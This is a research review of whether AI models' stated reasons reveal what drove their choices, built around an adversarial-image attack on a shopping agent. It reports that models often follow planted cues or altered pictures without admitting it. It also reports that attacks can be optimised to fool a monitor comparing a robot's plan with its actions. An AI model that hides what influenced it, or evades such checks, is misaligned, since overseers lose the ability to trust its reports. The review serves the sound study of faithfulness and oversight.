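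An example from Rahimiakbar and colleagues fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL correctly called a polygon purple, but when the picture carried marks favouring "red", it reported the shape as red and chose that answer. The rationale did not contradict itself, and only someone who could see the picture would have noticed the error. An attack that changes how a model perceives a product could leave equally consistent reasoning in the log.

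### Claims to have looked again

Models that reason at length often write that they are checking the picture again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether such statements are true. They let a model reason about a picture, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer. A model that looked again should have noticed the change and answered for the new picture.

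The 15 open models usually did not adjust when the researchers swapped the picture during their reasoning. Across 800 pairs of pictures, the largest "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the new picture, but 34.1% after a swap. The ordinary version, which doesn't have the same training in long reasoning, fell from 81.1% to 61.3%. The more of its earlier reasoning a model kept, the worse it did. Accuracy was similar or lower when the swap came at a point where the model itself had written a phrase like "wait", so the artificial sentence did not cause the drop.

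The models could still see the new picture. When the request to look again came from the user in a separate message, the large thinking model's accuracy recovered to 85.4%. Shi, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention to the picture, which rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own statement. Doubling the attention weights on the picture also raised a smaller thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

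However, attention can explain only part of the difference. In the large model, attention to the picture was lower before the user's request than before the model's own statement, so much of the steeper rise made up for that. After the request, it was only about 18% higher than after the statement in one measured layer, and practically equal in another. Such small differences alone seem unlikely to explain the rise in accuracy from 34% to 85%.

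A picture never changes halfway through ordinary reasoning, so models' failure to notice the swap may exaggerate how little they look at a picture that stays the same. But the result does show that when a model writes "let me check the image again", this is poor evidence that it checked.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) kept the picture in place rather than swapping it, and put one false statement about it at the start of the model's reasoning. On natural scenes that the ten models could otherwise handle, the models recovered from the false statement only 50% of the time, compared with 86% when the evidence was text. If an agent begins by calling a $499 machine "the basic model", it may not correct itself even with the photograph in view. This also complicates the idea that reasons merely follow the choice, because a sentence early in the reasoning changed the answer.

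### What answers and explanations draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, compared the inputs that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation. They used Shapley values, which measure how much a piece of input changes the probability of the output, averaged over many combinations of the other pieces. Adding up the sizes of these values gives Φ_T for the text and Φ_I for the picture, and the text's share of the influence is

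Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

In four models with about 7 billion parameters each, the text's share was 85% to 97% for answers to general questions about pictures. The models relied more on the picture when explaining their answers. Across the tasks tested, the text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations than for answers, especially when the model reasoned before answering.

We would expect this if a model chose its answer mainly from the text and then used the picture to justify it. But explanations usually describe the picture, so they would rely on it more than answers do even if the stated reasons were accurate. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, showed a smaller difference than the other three.

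An attacked shopping agent would probably show the reverse mismatch. The altered picture drives its choice, while its explanation is often about price or value. The same measurement could test this, but Parcalabescu and Frank didn't study adversarial pictures.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

One objection to the sceptical view is that its best evidence comes from models that were never trained to reason. If reinforcement learning makes models state more of what influenced their choices, the problem may shrink as they improve.

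Results on text-only reasoning models give this objection some support. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the share of rationales that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, the 2025 paper also found that further reinforcement learning brought only modest gains, which levelled off.

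The figures also depend on how researchers classify the rationales. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same rationales gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Admissions also do not always reach the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the models' hidden reasoning and visible answers for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, such words appeared in both texts in 32.4%, only in the hidden reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Keywords such as "source" and "pattern" can appear by chance, particularly in long reasoning, so the 55.4% may be too high. But a shopper who sees only a short summary would probably miss many of the admissions that an engineer with the full log could find.

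For vision-language models, it also matters whether the reader already suspects a particular cue. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues planted misleading hints in the text of maths problems whose full content was in the picture, then had another model judge the rationales. When told that there might have been a hint, the judge did fairly well on reasoning-trained models, whose rationales tended to mention hints. When asked only whether the answer had come from the text or the picture, it did worse on those models, because their fluent reasoning worked the hint into what looked like an analysis of the picture. Ordinary models' shorter rationales were easier to judge because they more often contradicted the picture. An engineer investigating a bad purchase, like the judge in the second test, usually doesn't know which cue to look for.

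The latest models give mixed results. Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran small tests with misleading cues in both the text and the picture. GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned either cue. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 19 of 21 such questions and mentioned at least one cue in 15 of those cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 pictures of polygons and mentioned at least one every time. Mentioning the text cue alone counted, so these figures don't show how often the models would admit a purely visual influence.

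### From quiz questions to purchases

Another objection is that all these cues are artificial. An exam question with a planted hint is very different from a shop page with a perturbed photograph. The tests also have weaknesses. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that different tests based on editing the input have given faithfulness scores from 0% to 100% for the same models and data.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short program does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. They also applied the method to reasoning models and found behaviour whose cause was hard to predict from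 the written reasoning, including some unfaithful rationales. They caution against relying too much on tests with planted cues, citing a training method that gained 35 percentage points in such a test but only 2 on more general questions.

Similar cues do influence purchases:

- *A Cue's Hidden Price* measured how much more a product could cost before a seller's claim stopped making up for the difference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found premiums of up to 21.4% among the strongest claims in their tests with headphones and coffee machines.
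- In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents operating a screen chose a product about 50% of the time without a nudge. The rate rose to between 86% and 92% when the page had preselected the product, and to between 96% and 98% when it showed a social endorsement.
- *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that page position affected choices even when the instructions told the agent to ignore it. In one set of runs, a place in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 1.9 normally and by about 1.5 with that instruction.

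Position is especially relevant because models in the quiz tests almost never mentioned its influence on their answers. But the shopping results don't show whether agents give the real reasons for their choices. Buecheler and colleagues, for example, allowed only "Left" or "Right" as a reply. To test whether shopping agents hide such influences, someone would have to plant a cue on a shop page, confirm that it changes the purchase, and check whether the agent mentions it. Until then, the claim that they do rests on an analogy with quiz questions, though the analogy is fairly close for position and badges.

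The analogy is weaker for adversarial pictures. A thicker box adds an irrelevant mark to a picture, whereas PriceBlind's decoupling loss moves the model's embedding of the product towards those of cheap goods. The model cannot describe the pixel changes, but it may be able to describe their effect. If the attack makes the model represent a $499 machine as similar to a plain plastic one, "this looks like the most basic model" could accurately report how the machine appears to the model, even though that impression is false.

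## The view that the reasons carry real information about the failure

On this view, an agent's explanation can narrow the search for the cause of a mistake even when it doesn't name that cause, because explanations vary with the errors behind them. Suppose an engineer reads the logs of two bad purchases. In the first, the agent wrote that the espresso machine costs $39. In the second, it gave the correct price of $499 and called the machine basic. Neither explanation mentions altered pixels, but the engineer might start with how the agent matched prices to products in the first case, and with how the model represents the photograph in the second.

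Researchers who study reasoning about pictures already use a model's stated reasoning to diagnose its failures. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) sorts failed answers by hand into mistakes of perception, visual reasoning, textual reasoning and understanding of the question, among others. This sorting assumes that the text shows what the model perceived and where its reasoning went wrong.

The weak form of this view is that a changed rationale is a sign of a changed decision. The strong form is that the content of the rationale also shows what the model got wrong. There is good evidence for the weak form, but an engineer can use the rationale to locate a fault only if the strong form is true.

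### Attacks on the answer that also change the reasoning

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the view in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*. They attacked three open models, MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The models wrote a rationale and then the letter of an option. In the researchers' "answer attack", the loss covered only that letter, so it did not reward changing the rationale. Yet the rationale also changed in 100% of successful attacks on MiniGPT4, 98% on LLaVA and 84% on OpenFlamingo.

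Some of the new rationales seem to show what went wrong, which the letter of the answer alone would not reveal. Given an altered photograph of a panda, a model described "a black and white photograph of a bison" and answered "bison". Wang and colleagues infer that it mistook the panda's colouring for that of a black-and-white photograph. In another example, a model mistook a panda's dark eye patches for sunglasses and the panda for a monkey.

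The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because some detail can easily change in a rationale of three or more sentences, and because there is no comparison to failed attacks or random noise. Wang and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 100 cases per model, separating key changes, which affect words needed to work out the answer, from trivial changes, which do not. If the answer depends on the picture showing books, for example, a rationale that still mentions books has changed only trivially. Successful attacks usually came with key changes, and models whose rationales changed trivially or not at all tended to keep the right answer.

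These cases came from a different attack, which rewarded changes in the rationale as well as the answer. The definition also partly guarantees the result, because in the researchers' examples the key word is the answer itself, repeated in the rationale. A model that changes its answer and keeps its rationale consistent with the new one will therefore make a key change, whatever caused the switch.

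To help locate a cause, a rationale has to tell the engineer more than the answer already does. Write *R* for the rationale, *A* for the answer and *C* for the cause of the error. The rationale is informative about the cause only if

P(*R* | *C*, *A*)

differs between causes that lead to the same answer. The bison rationale also mentions a shaggy coat and a long mane, which fit almost any bison. A model that had settled on "bison" because of a misleading hint might have written the same. The remark about a black-and-white photograph is more informative, because descriptions of bison rarely include it. The rationale came before the letter, but the model may already have favoured "bison" by then.

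A false description also doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, models that adopted the planted false statement usually attended to the picture about as much as models that recovered from it. In two models the researchers examined more closely, attention inside the object's outline was still 1.5 and 3.9 times as dense as in the rest of the picture. An engineer who read only the text might attribute to perception an error that came from an earlier sentence.

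### Does reasoning first make a model harder to fool?

If a model's answer depends on its rationale, an attacker has to change both, so a model that reasons before answering should be harder to fool. Wang and colleagues found that such models were harder to fool. The table shows accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense about a pictured scene.

| Model | No reasoning, no attack (%) | No reasoning, answer attack (%) | Reasoning first, answer attack (%) |
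| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 61.4 | 0.8 | 16.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | 34.8 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.2 | 0.7 | 36.2 |

The comparison somewhat favours reasoning, because the researchers used only questions that each model had answered correctly when it reasoned first. MiniGPT4 therefore started at 100% accuracy with reasoning and 61% without. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since after the attack MiniGPT4 kept about 16% of its starting accuracy with reasoning and 1% without.

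Most of the protection disappeared when the attack also pushed the model to skip its reasoning, which cut MiniGPT4's accuracy to 2.9%. An attack that rewarded changes in the rationale was less reliable. It lowered LLaVA's accuracy further, to 21.9%, but left MiniGPT4's at 29.1%, well above the 16.1% under the simpler answer attack. Wang and colleagues explain that it is hard to find and change exactly the words that matter.

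All three models date from 2023. Later studies have tested related claims on other models and tasks, with mixed results. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that reasoning with visual steps improved accuracy but made models more sensitive to changes in the picture.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared models that control robot arms. Under a strong white-box attack with a budget of 8/255, a model that wrote out a plan completed 49.8% of its tasks, and one that acted directly completed 18.2%. Under a weaker, single-step attack, the planning model completed 55.8% and the direct one 83.5%. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the researchers also tested the planning model with and without its written plan, adding random noise to its camera picture, and detected no significant difference.

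The same study gives more support to the idea that text and behaviour change together. Under the single-step attack, the more the written plan changed from its original wording, the more the robot's movement tended to deviate. The correlation was 0.44, so changes in the text accounted for about 19% of the variation in the movement. A monitor could use this correlation, but it would often be wrong about individual cases.

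### When a driving model changes its explanation

In the largest test of this link, *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia driving model that writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and plans a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean camera images and then under eight forms of interference: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, plus darkness and glare. This gave 15,968 comparisons with a clean run.

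The explanation changed in 5,443 cases, and in these the planned path deviated from the clean one by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. In one scene, the model went from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to driving on, on the grounds that nothing needed its attention.

The metres here are not the distance between the two paths at a typical point. If *d*ₜ is the distance at point *t*, the study measures

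√(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆₄²)

Two paths that are 1 metre apart at every point would score 8 metres, so the averages of 21.8 and 4.1 correspond to typical distances of roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres. The ratio is the same, but the deviations are much smaller than they first appear.

An explanation counted as changed if any word differed, so many of the changes could have been harmless rewordings. However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action word or referred to a different object.

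Across the eight kinds of interference, the correlation between how often explanations changed and how far paths deviated was 0.99. This is weak evidence about individual scenes, because stronger interference would increase both even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The comparison within each kind of interference is better evidence. Paths with a changed explanation deviated 13.5 times as much as the others in light fog, but only 2.7 times as much under the heaviest noise, where paths often shifted without any change in the text.

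Part of the gap may come from how the model uses random numbers. It samples both its words and its path, and the researchers reset the random seed before each run. If both steps draw on the same sequence, the path gets the same numbers when the explanation is unchanged but different ones when its length changes. The path could then shift for reasons unrelated to the scene. Rerunning the clean scenes with different seeds would show how large this effect is.

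Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as correlational, because the same upstream error could affect the text and the path separately. They also used natural interference such as fog, which has no particular target. An attacker, by contrast, can choose pixel changes that alter the action without changing the text.

#### Does the content of the explanation match the path?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the same model and three others. They erased an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera pictures and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object. This supports the strong form of the view, because the content of the explanations changed with what was in the pictures.

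But the explanations did not reliably predict what the car would do. When Alpamayo-R1's explanation described a move to the left or right, the car's path ended on that side in only 59 of 121 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. This test may be too strict, because it uses only the end of the path, and a car that moves right to pass a truck may have returned to its lane by then. Another model, AutoVLA, went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, so the mismatch is not inevitable.

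Training for consistency might help. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning meant to make the model's reasoning agree with its driving. Manalu and colleagues report that the R1 model they tested had not received this training. Its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, was trained with reinforcement learning, but its driving matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes.

The two studies suggest that a change in Alpamayo-R1's explanation is a useful sign that something has gone wrong, but that the new explanation describes the manoeuvre poorly. Similarly, the reason in a shopping agent's log might change whenever its choice changes and still mislead the engineer about why.

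### Using explanations to predict behaviour

The best recent evidence for the strong form comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model might be asked whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

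If *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

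This design answers much of the objection that explanations merely follow the answer. The predictor has the original answer with or without the explanation, so any gain must come from what the explanation adds. Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers. Those explanations helped less than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger, so the model's own explanations contained more than another model's plausible guess.

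In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

Someone could apply the method to PriceBlind by giving a predictor the log of a bad purchase and asking what the agent would do if the price rose to $900, or if the seller restored the original photograph. A reason such as "good value at $499" might help with the question about the price, but it is harder to see how it would help with the photograph. In their tests, Mayne and colleagues changed only features that the prompt stated in words, such as age or salary, whereas no text on the shop page describes the altered pixels.

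### Asking a model how much each attribute counts

An engineer can also ask an agent directly how much it cares about price. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether such answers are accurate by giving models preferences that the researchers knew. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth was buying a flat, for instance, and Thor a refrigerator. Every option had five attributes, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The better option was the one with the higher score:

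*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Here each *x* is the value of an attribute, such as floor space, and each *w* is its weight. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker but never showed the models the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense could not help the models infer them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

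After the training, the researchers used new choices to estimate the weights the models actually used. They asked the models to state these weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work them out by rereading their choices. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, it was 0.10 and −0.01.

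Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct statements of the weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. At a correlation of 0.7, the stated weights account for about half the variation in the actual ones.

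Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models got these answers by examining their own processing. Learning to choose in a certain way may also teach a model to describe itself that way, without any such examination. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found a simple case in which a small model trained to begin its answers with particular words could then state which word it would begin with, despite never being trained on that question. Self-examination and learned self-description could both give an engineer accurate reports, but a learned self-description would probably not change when something unusual affects a single decision.

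Later work has also found limits. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), two models chose between options with six attributes. Their choices were largely predictable from their past behaviour, but the attributes they named as important only partly matched those that drove the choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adopts the design of Plunkett and colleagues and separately scores how well the choices follow the trained preferences and how well the model's reports match its choices. The distinction matters because an attacked agent could fail to follow the user's instructions and still accurately report the basis for its choices.

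However, the weights in these experiments are stable, while an adversarial picture affects only one page. Suppose an agent normally gives price a weight of 80, but an altered photograph makes it treat price as if the weight were 10 for one purchase. If asked how much it cares about price, the agent may still answer 80. That would be accurate about its shopping in general but wrong about the purchase under investigation.

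### Can a model notice a state that someone planted in it?

If models could notice unusual states while they work, their reports might cover a single attacked purchase too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's internal numbers as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average over other words. He then added the result, **v**, to the model's internal state **h** at one layer during an unrelated conversation:

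**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

The number *α* sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word for the injected thought, so that it couldn't infer the answer from what it had already written.

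Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials that had none. But the explanation in the prompt seems to have mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A shopping agent normally isn't asked even that question.

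Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an attack could mislead an agent about its own choice. He inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier internal state. Its account therefore depended partly on that earlier state. An altered photograph changes a shopping agent's internal state before the agent clicks, so the agent might then describe the wrong click as deliberate.

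Several follow-ups suggest that models detect a disturbance more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 words on two large open models. Across layers, Qwen3 reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials but named the right word in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Some reports of an injection may also reflect a general tendency to say yes, because at one setting an injected Qwen3 reported in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands.

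*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detecting and naming to largely separate parts of a model. It also found that models may detect more than they report. When the researchers disabled the internal direction behind refusals in Gemma 3, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

A model may find it harder to recognise that a product picture has been altered because the picture arrives through its input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models could not reliably tell a manipulated text from a manipulated internal state, so they may be responding to irregularities in general. *Latent Introspection* (2026) points out that changing the input also changes the internal state. A model that confuses the two may therefore have noticed the disturbance but mistaken its source.

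If an agent could report that something about a listing seemed off, it could pause the purchase even without identifying the source, and an engineer could look for the cause later. But none of these experiments used adversarial pictures, and the nearest comparison is discouraging. Lindsey also injected random patterns, which have no known meaning. At four times the strength he had used for words, Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 out of 100, and the words it then named showed no pattern. PriceBlind's changes aren't random, though, so their effect may be easier to name.

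An attacker with access to the model could also optimise the picture to suppress any such warning. Trinh and colleagues tested a check that compared a robot's written plan with its movements. It detected simple tampering almost perfectly but did no better than chance once attackers took the check into account.

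## The view that only measurements inside the model can show the cause

According to a third view of stated reasons, an engineer can find the cause of an agent's bad purchase only by measuring what happens inside the model. The agent's explanation and its click both come at the end of a long computation, and very different faults in that computation could produce the same explanation and the same click. The model's internal values show more of what happened in between.

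Qian and Kang partly share this view. They treat the three patterns in their logs as symptoms and look for the mechanism in the model's attention. But measurements inside the model also need interpretation. If attention to the price drops whenever the agent buys the wrong machine, the drop may have caused the purchase, or it may have resulted from a choice the model had already made.

### Attention, layers and a heat map

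Qian and Kang measured how Qwen-VL divided its attention on unaltered pages and on pages with a PriceBlind photograph:

| Page | Visual tokens | Price text tokens | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| PriceBlind | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

A token here is one position in the model's input. The shares in each row add up to 1. The standard deviations are between 0.03 and 0.07, so the shift is large compared with the spread, although the paper doesn't report how many runs it averaged.

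The shift was largest in layers 20 to 28 of the model's 32 and minimal in layers 1 to 10. The correlation between a layer's depth and the size of its shift was 0.73. Qian and Kang infer that the attack leaves the processing of simple visual features intact and changes how the model interprets them later.

The reported p-value for this correlation, below 0.001, treats the 32 layers as independent observations, but each layer works on the output of the one before. We would also expect a shift in late layers if attention followed the decision. The model has to locate the espresso machine to write its position, and it may attend to the machine's picture for that reason alone. Asking the model for the most expensive item on an unaltered page would test this. If attention to the pictures rose just as much there, the shift would only show which item the model was about to click.

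The paper also includes two heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that colours each region of an image by how strongly the model's output depends on the internal features there. The colour covers the prices on the unaltered page and the product picture on the attacked page. One pair of maps can only illustrate the idea. Qian and Kang say that the attention figures support their explanation but are not "a standalone causal proof".

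### The inequality and the measured averages

From their attention calculation, in which the attack changes the picture's key by Δ, Qian and Kang derive a condition for the picture to win out over the price. If *w*ᵥ and *w*ₜ are the attention weights on the picture and the price text before the attack, the picture ends up with more weight when

*q* · Δ > √*d* · log(*w*ₜ / *w*ᵥ)

The paper doesn't substitute its measured averages into this inequality. With those averages, the ratio *w*ₜ / *w*ᵥ is 0.28/0.32, or 0.875, and its logarithm is about −0.13. The right-hand side is therefore negative, and the inequality holds even when Δ is zero and the picture is unaltered. On unaltered pages, visual tokens already receive more attention than price text, yet the agent chooses the expensive item only 4% of the time. Greater attention to visual tokens therefore can't be what separates wrong purchases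 from right ones.

The size of the gap could still matter. Visual tokens receive about 1.1 times as much attention as price text on unaltered pages and 5.3 times as much under attack. The agent might start to fail somewhere between these values, but the inequality doesn't predict where.

The same averages allow another check. If only the visual scores had changed, all other tokens would have lost attention in equal proportion. With 0.58 on the visual tokens, 0.42 is left to divide between price text and the rest, which had 0.28 and 0.40 before. The price text should then receive

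0.42 × 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.40) ≈ 0.17

The measured value is 0.11, so the price text lost more than its proportional share. Taken at face value, this means the attack also lowered the price text's own score. That could happen if the altered photograph affected how the encoder represents the price tag beside it. The price would then be harder for the model to use and would also face stronger competition.

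But averages over many heads and layers need not obey a formula for a single head. Suppose that a model has only two heads. Head A attends mostly to prices, head B ignores them, and the attack raises the visual score in head A and changes nothing else:

| Head and page | Visual tokens | Price text tokens | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, unaltered | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| A, attacked | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
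| B, both pages | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The averages of these two heads match all six of Qian and Kang's figures, including the 0.11. The figures are therefore compatible with both an attack that changes only the visual scores and one that also weakens the price text. Results for individual heads could distinguish between the two.

The paper also doesn't define "price text". In a screenshot the digits are part of the picture, so the patches that cover a price tag are visual tokens too. The term could refer to those patches or to characters that a separate text recogniser passed to the model. It is also unclear whether "visual tokens" means those from the attacker's photograph or from every picture on the page. If it means every picture, some of the extra attention may have gone to the picture of the cheap machine.

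### Changing attention instead of measuring it

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output well before shopping agents existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks that classify texts. They could often replace a network's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for that prediction.

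Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that choosing attention weights separately for each example, while the rest of the network stays fixed, doesn't show that a trained network could produce those weights. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. On some datasets, networks that spread their attention evenly did about as well as those with learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain.

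Both papers concern whether someone can infer the reason for a choice from attention weights. Whether those weights affect the choice is a separate question, which researchers can test by changing them. PriceBlind doesn't test this, because its loss rewards the wrong click and the shift in attention may be a by-product. PRAC's loss rewards attention to the attacker's picture, and the choice follows. Seip and Hein describe this as imposing attention to drive the output. This is much better evidence that attention affects the choice than a measured shift in attention, even though the altered pixels affect more than attention.

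In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) changed the weights directly without altering the picture. They gave models pictures of odd scenes with unfinished sentences, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%. Across 436 such examples, the model gave the usual word the higher probability only 27% of the time when the picture was included.

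The researchers then looked for the attention heads behind this. They checked which of the two words the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads favoured, and picked the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the word that fitted the scene. The scene-favouring heads gave about 60% of their attention to the picture, against 22% for the average head. To shift the model towards the usual word, they multiplied the scene-favouring heads' weights on the picture by 1 − *λ* and the usual-word heads' weights on the text by 1 + *λ*. A negative *λ* shifts the model towards the word that fits the scene.

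At the best setting, the model favored the usual word in 74% of examples, compared with 16% when the intervention was reversed. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads made little difference. Reducing the selected heads' attention to the picture did not change the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about objects, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the picture contradicts what the model has learned.

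This casts doubt on the value of averages over all heads. If 20 of 1,024 heads each moved 40% of their attention from the text to the picture, the average would change by less than 0.01. PriceBlind's average shift of 0.26 would require changes in at least a quarter of the heads, even if each moved all of its attention to the picture. Many of those heads may have no influence on which item the agent buys.

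Attention in well-chosen heads can also show which part of a picture influences the model's answer. When Ortu and colleagues deleted the 10% to 30% of patches that received the most attention from the scene-favouring heads, the model returned to the usual word much more often. Deleting patches chosen by a gradient-based method had a smaller effect, and deleting random patches had hardly any effect.

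### Activation patching on a blue strawberry

Some of the clearest causal evidence comes from pictures of objects in the wrong colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects and asked about either the colour in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") or the object's usual colour ("What color are most strawberries?"). LLaVA-NeXT answered the second kind of question correctly 84% of the time when the pictures showed the usual colours, but only 38% of the time when the objects were recoloured, often because it named the colour in the picture.

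The researchers applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see when the wrong colour took over. When the question was about most strawberries, the probability of the usual colour rose in the middle and later layers, but the colour in the picture often overtook it near the end. They also computed the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of question. Adding this difference to the state switched 92.5% of colour answers from being based on general knowledge to being based on the picture, and 74.6% of answers in a similar task about object sizes.

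Adding a vector to the whole state controls the answer without showing which parts of the model normally decide it. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for those parts with activation patching, which copies an internal result from one run of a model into another. For a blue strawberry it works like this:

1. Ask what colour the strawberry is here. The model answers "blue", and the researchers save the output of every attention head.
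2. Ask what colour a strawberry usually is, with the same picture. The model answers "red".
3. Repeat the second question, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the first run.

If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", that head carries information that decides between the two. The effect can also be partial. Let *D* be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The restoration score is

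*R* = (*D*_patched − *D*_usually) / (*D*_here − *D*_usually)

Suppose *D* is −4 when the question is about this strawberry, 2 when it is about strawberries in general, and −1 after the replacement. *R* is then (−1 − 2)/(−4 − 2), or 0.5, so this one head moved the model halfway from "red" to "blue".

In five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, most heads had scores near zero, and only 2.5% to 4.8% stood out. Lietzow and colleagues switched off the group of heads that contributed to the decision. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on general knowledge to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to use general knowledge.

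The results for PaliGemma matter most for PriceBlind. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that stood out had about 0.19 to 0.24 more of their attention on the picture when the question was about it. In PaliGemma, their attention to the picture hardly changed, although switching off the decisive heads was just as disruptive. These heads drew different information from the picture, so an engineer who measured only attention would have missed them.

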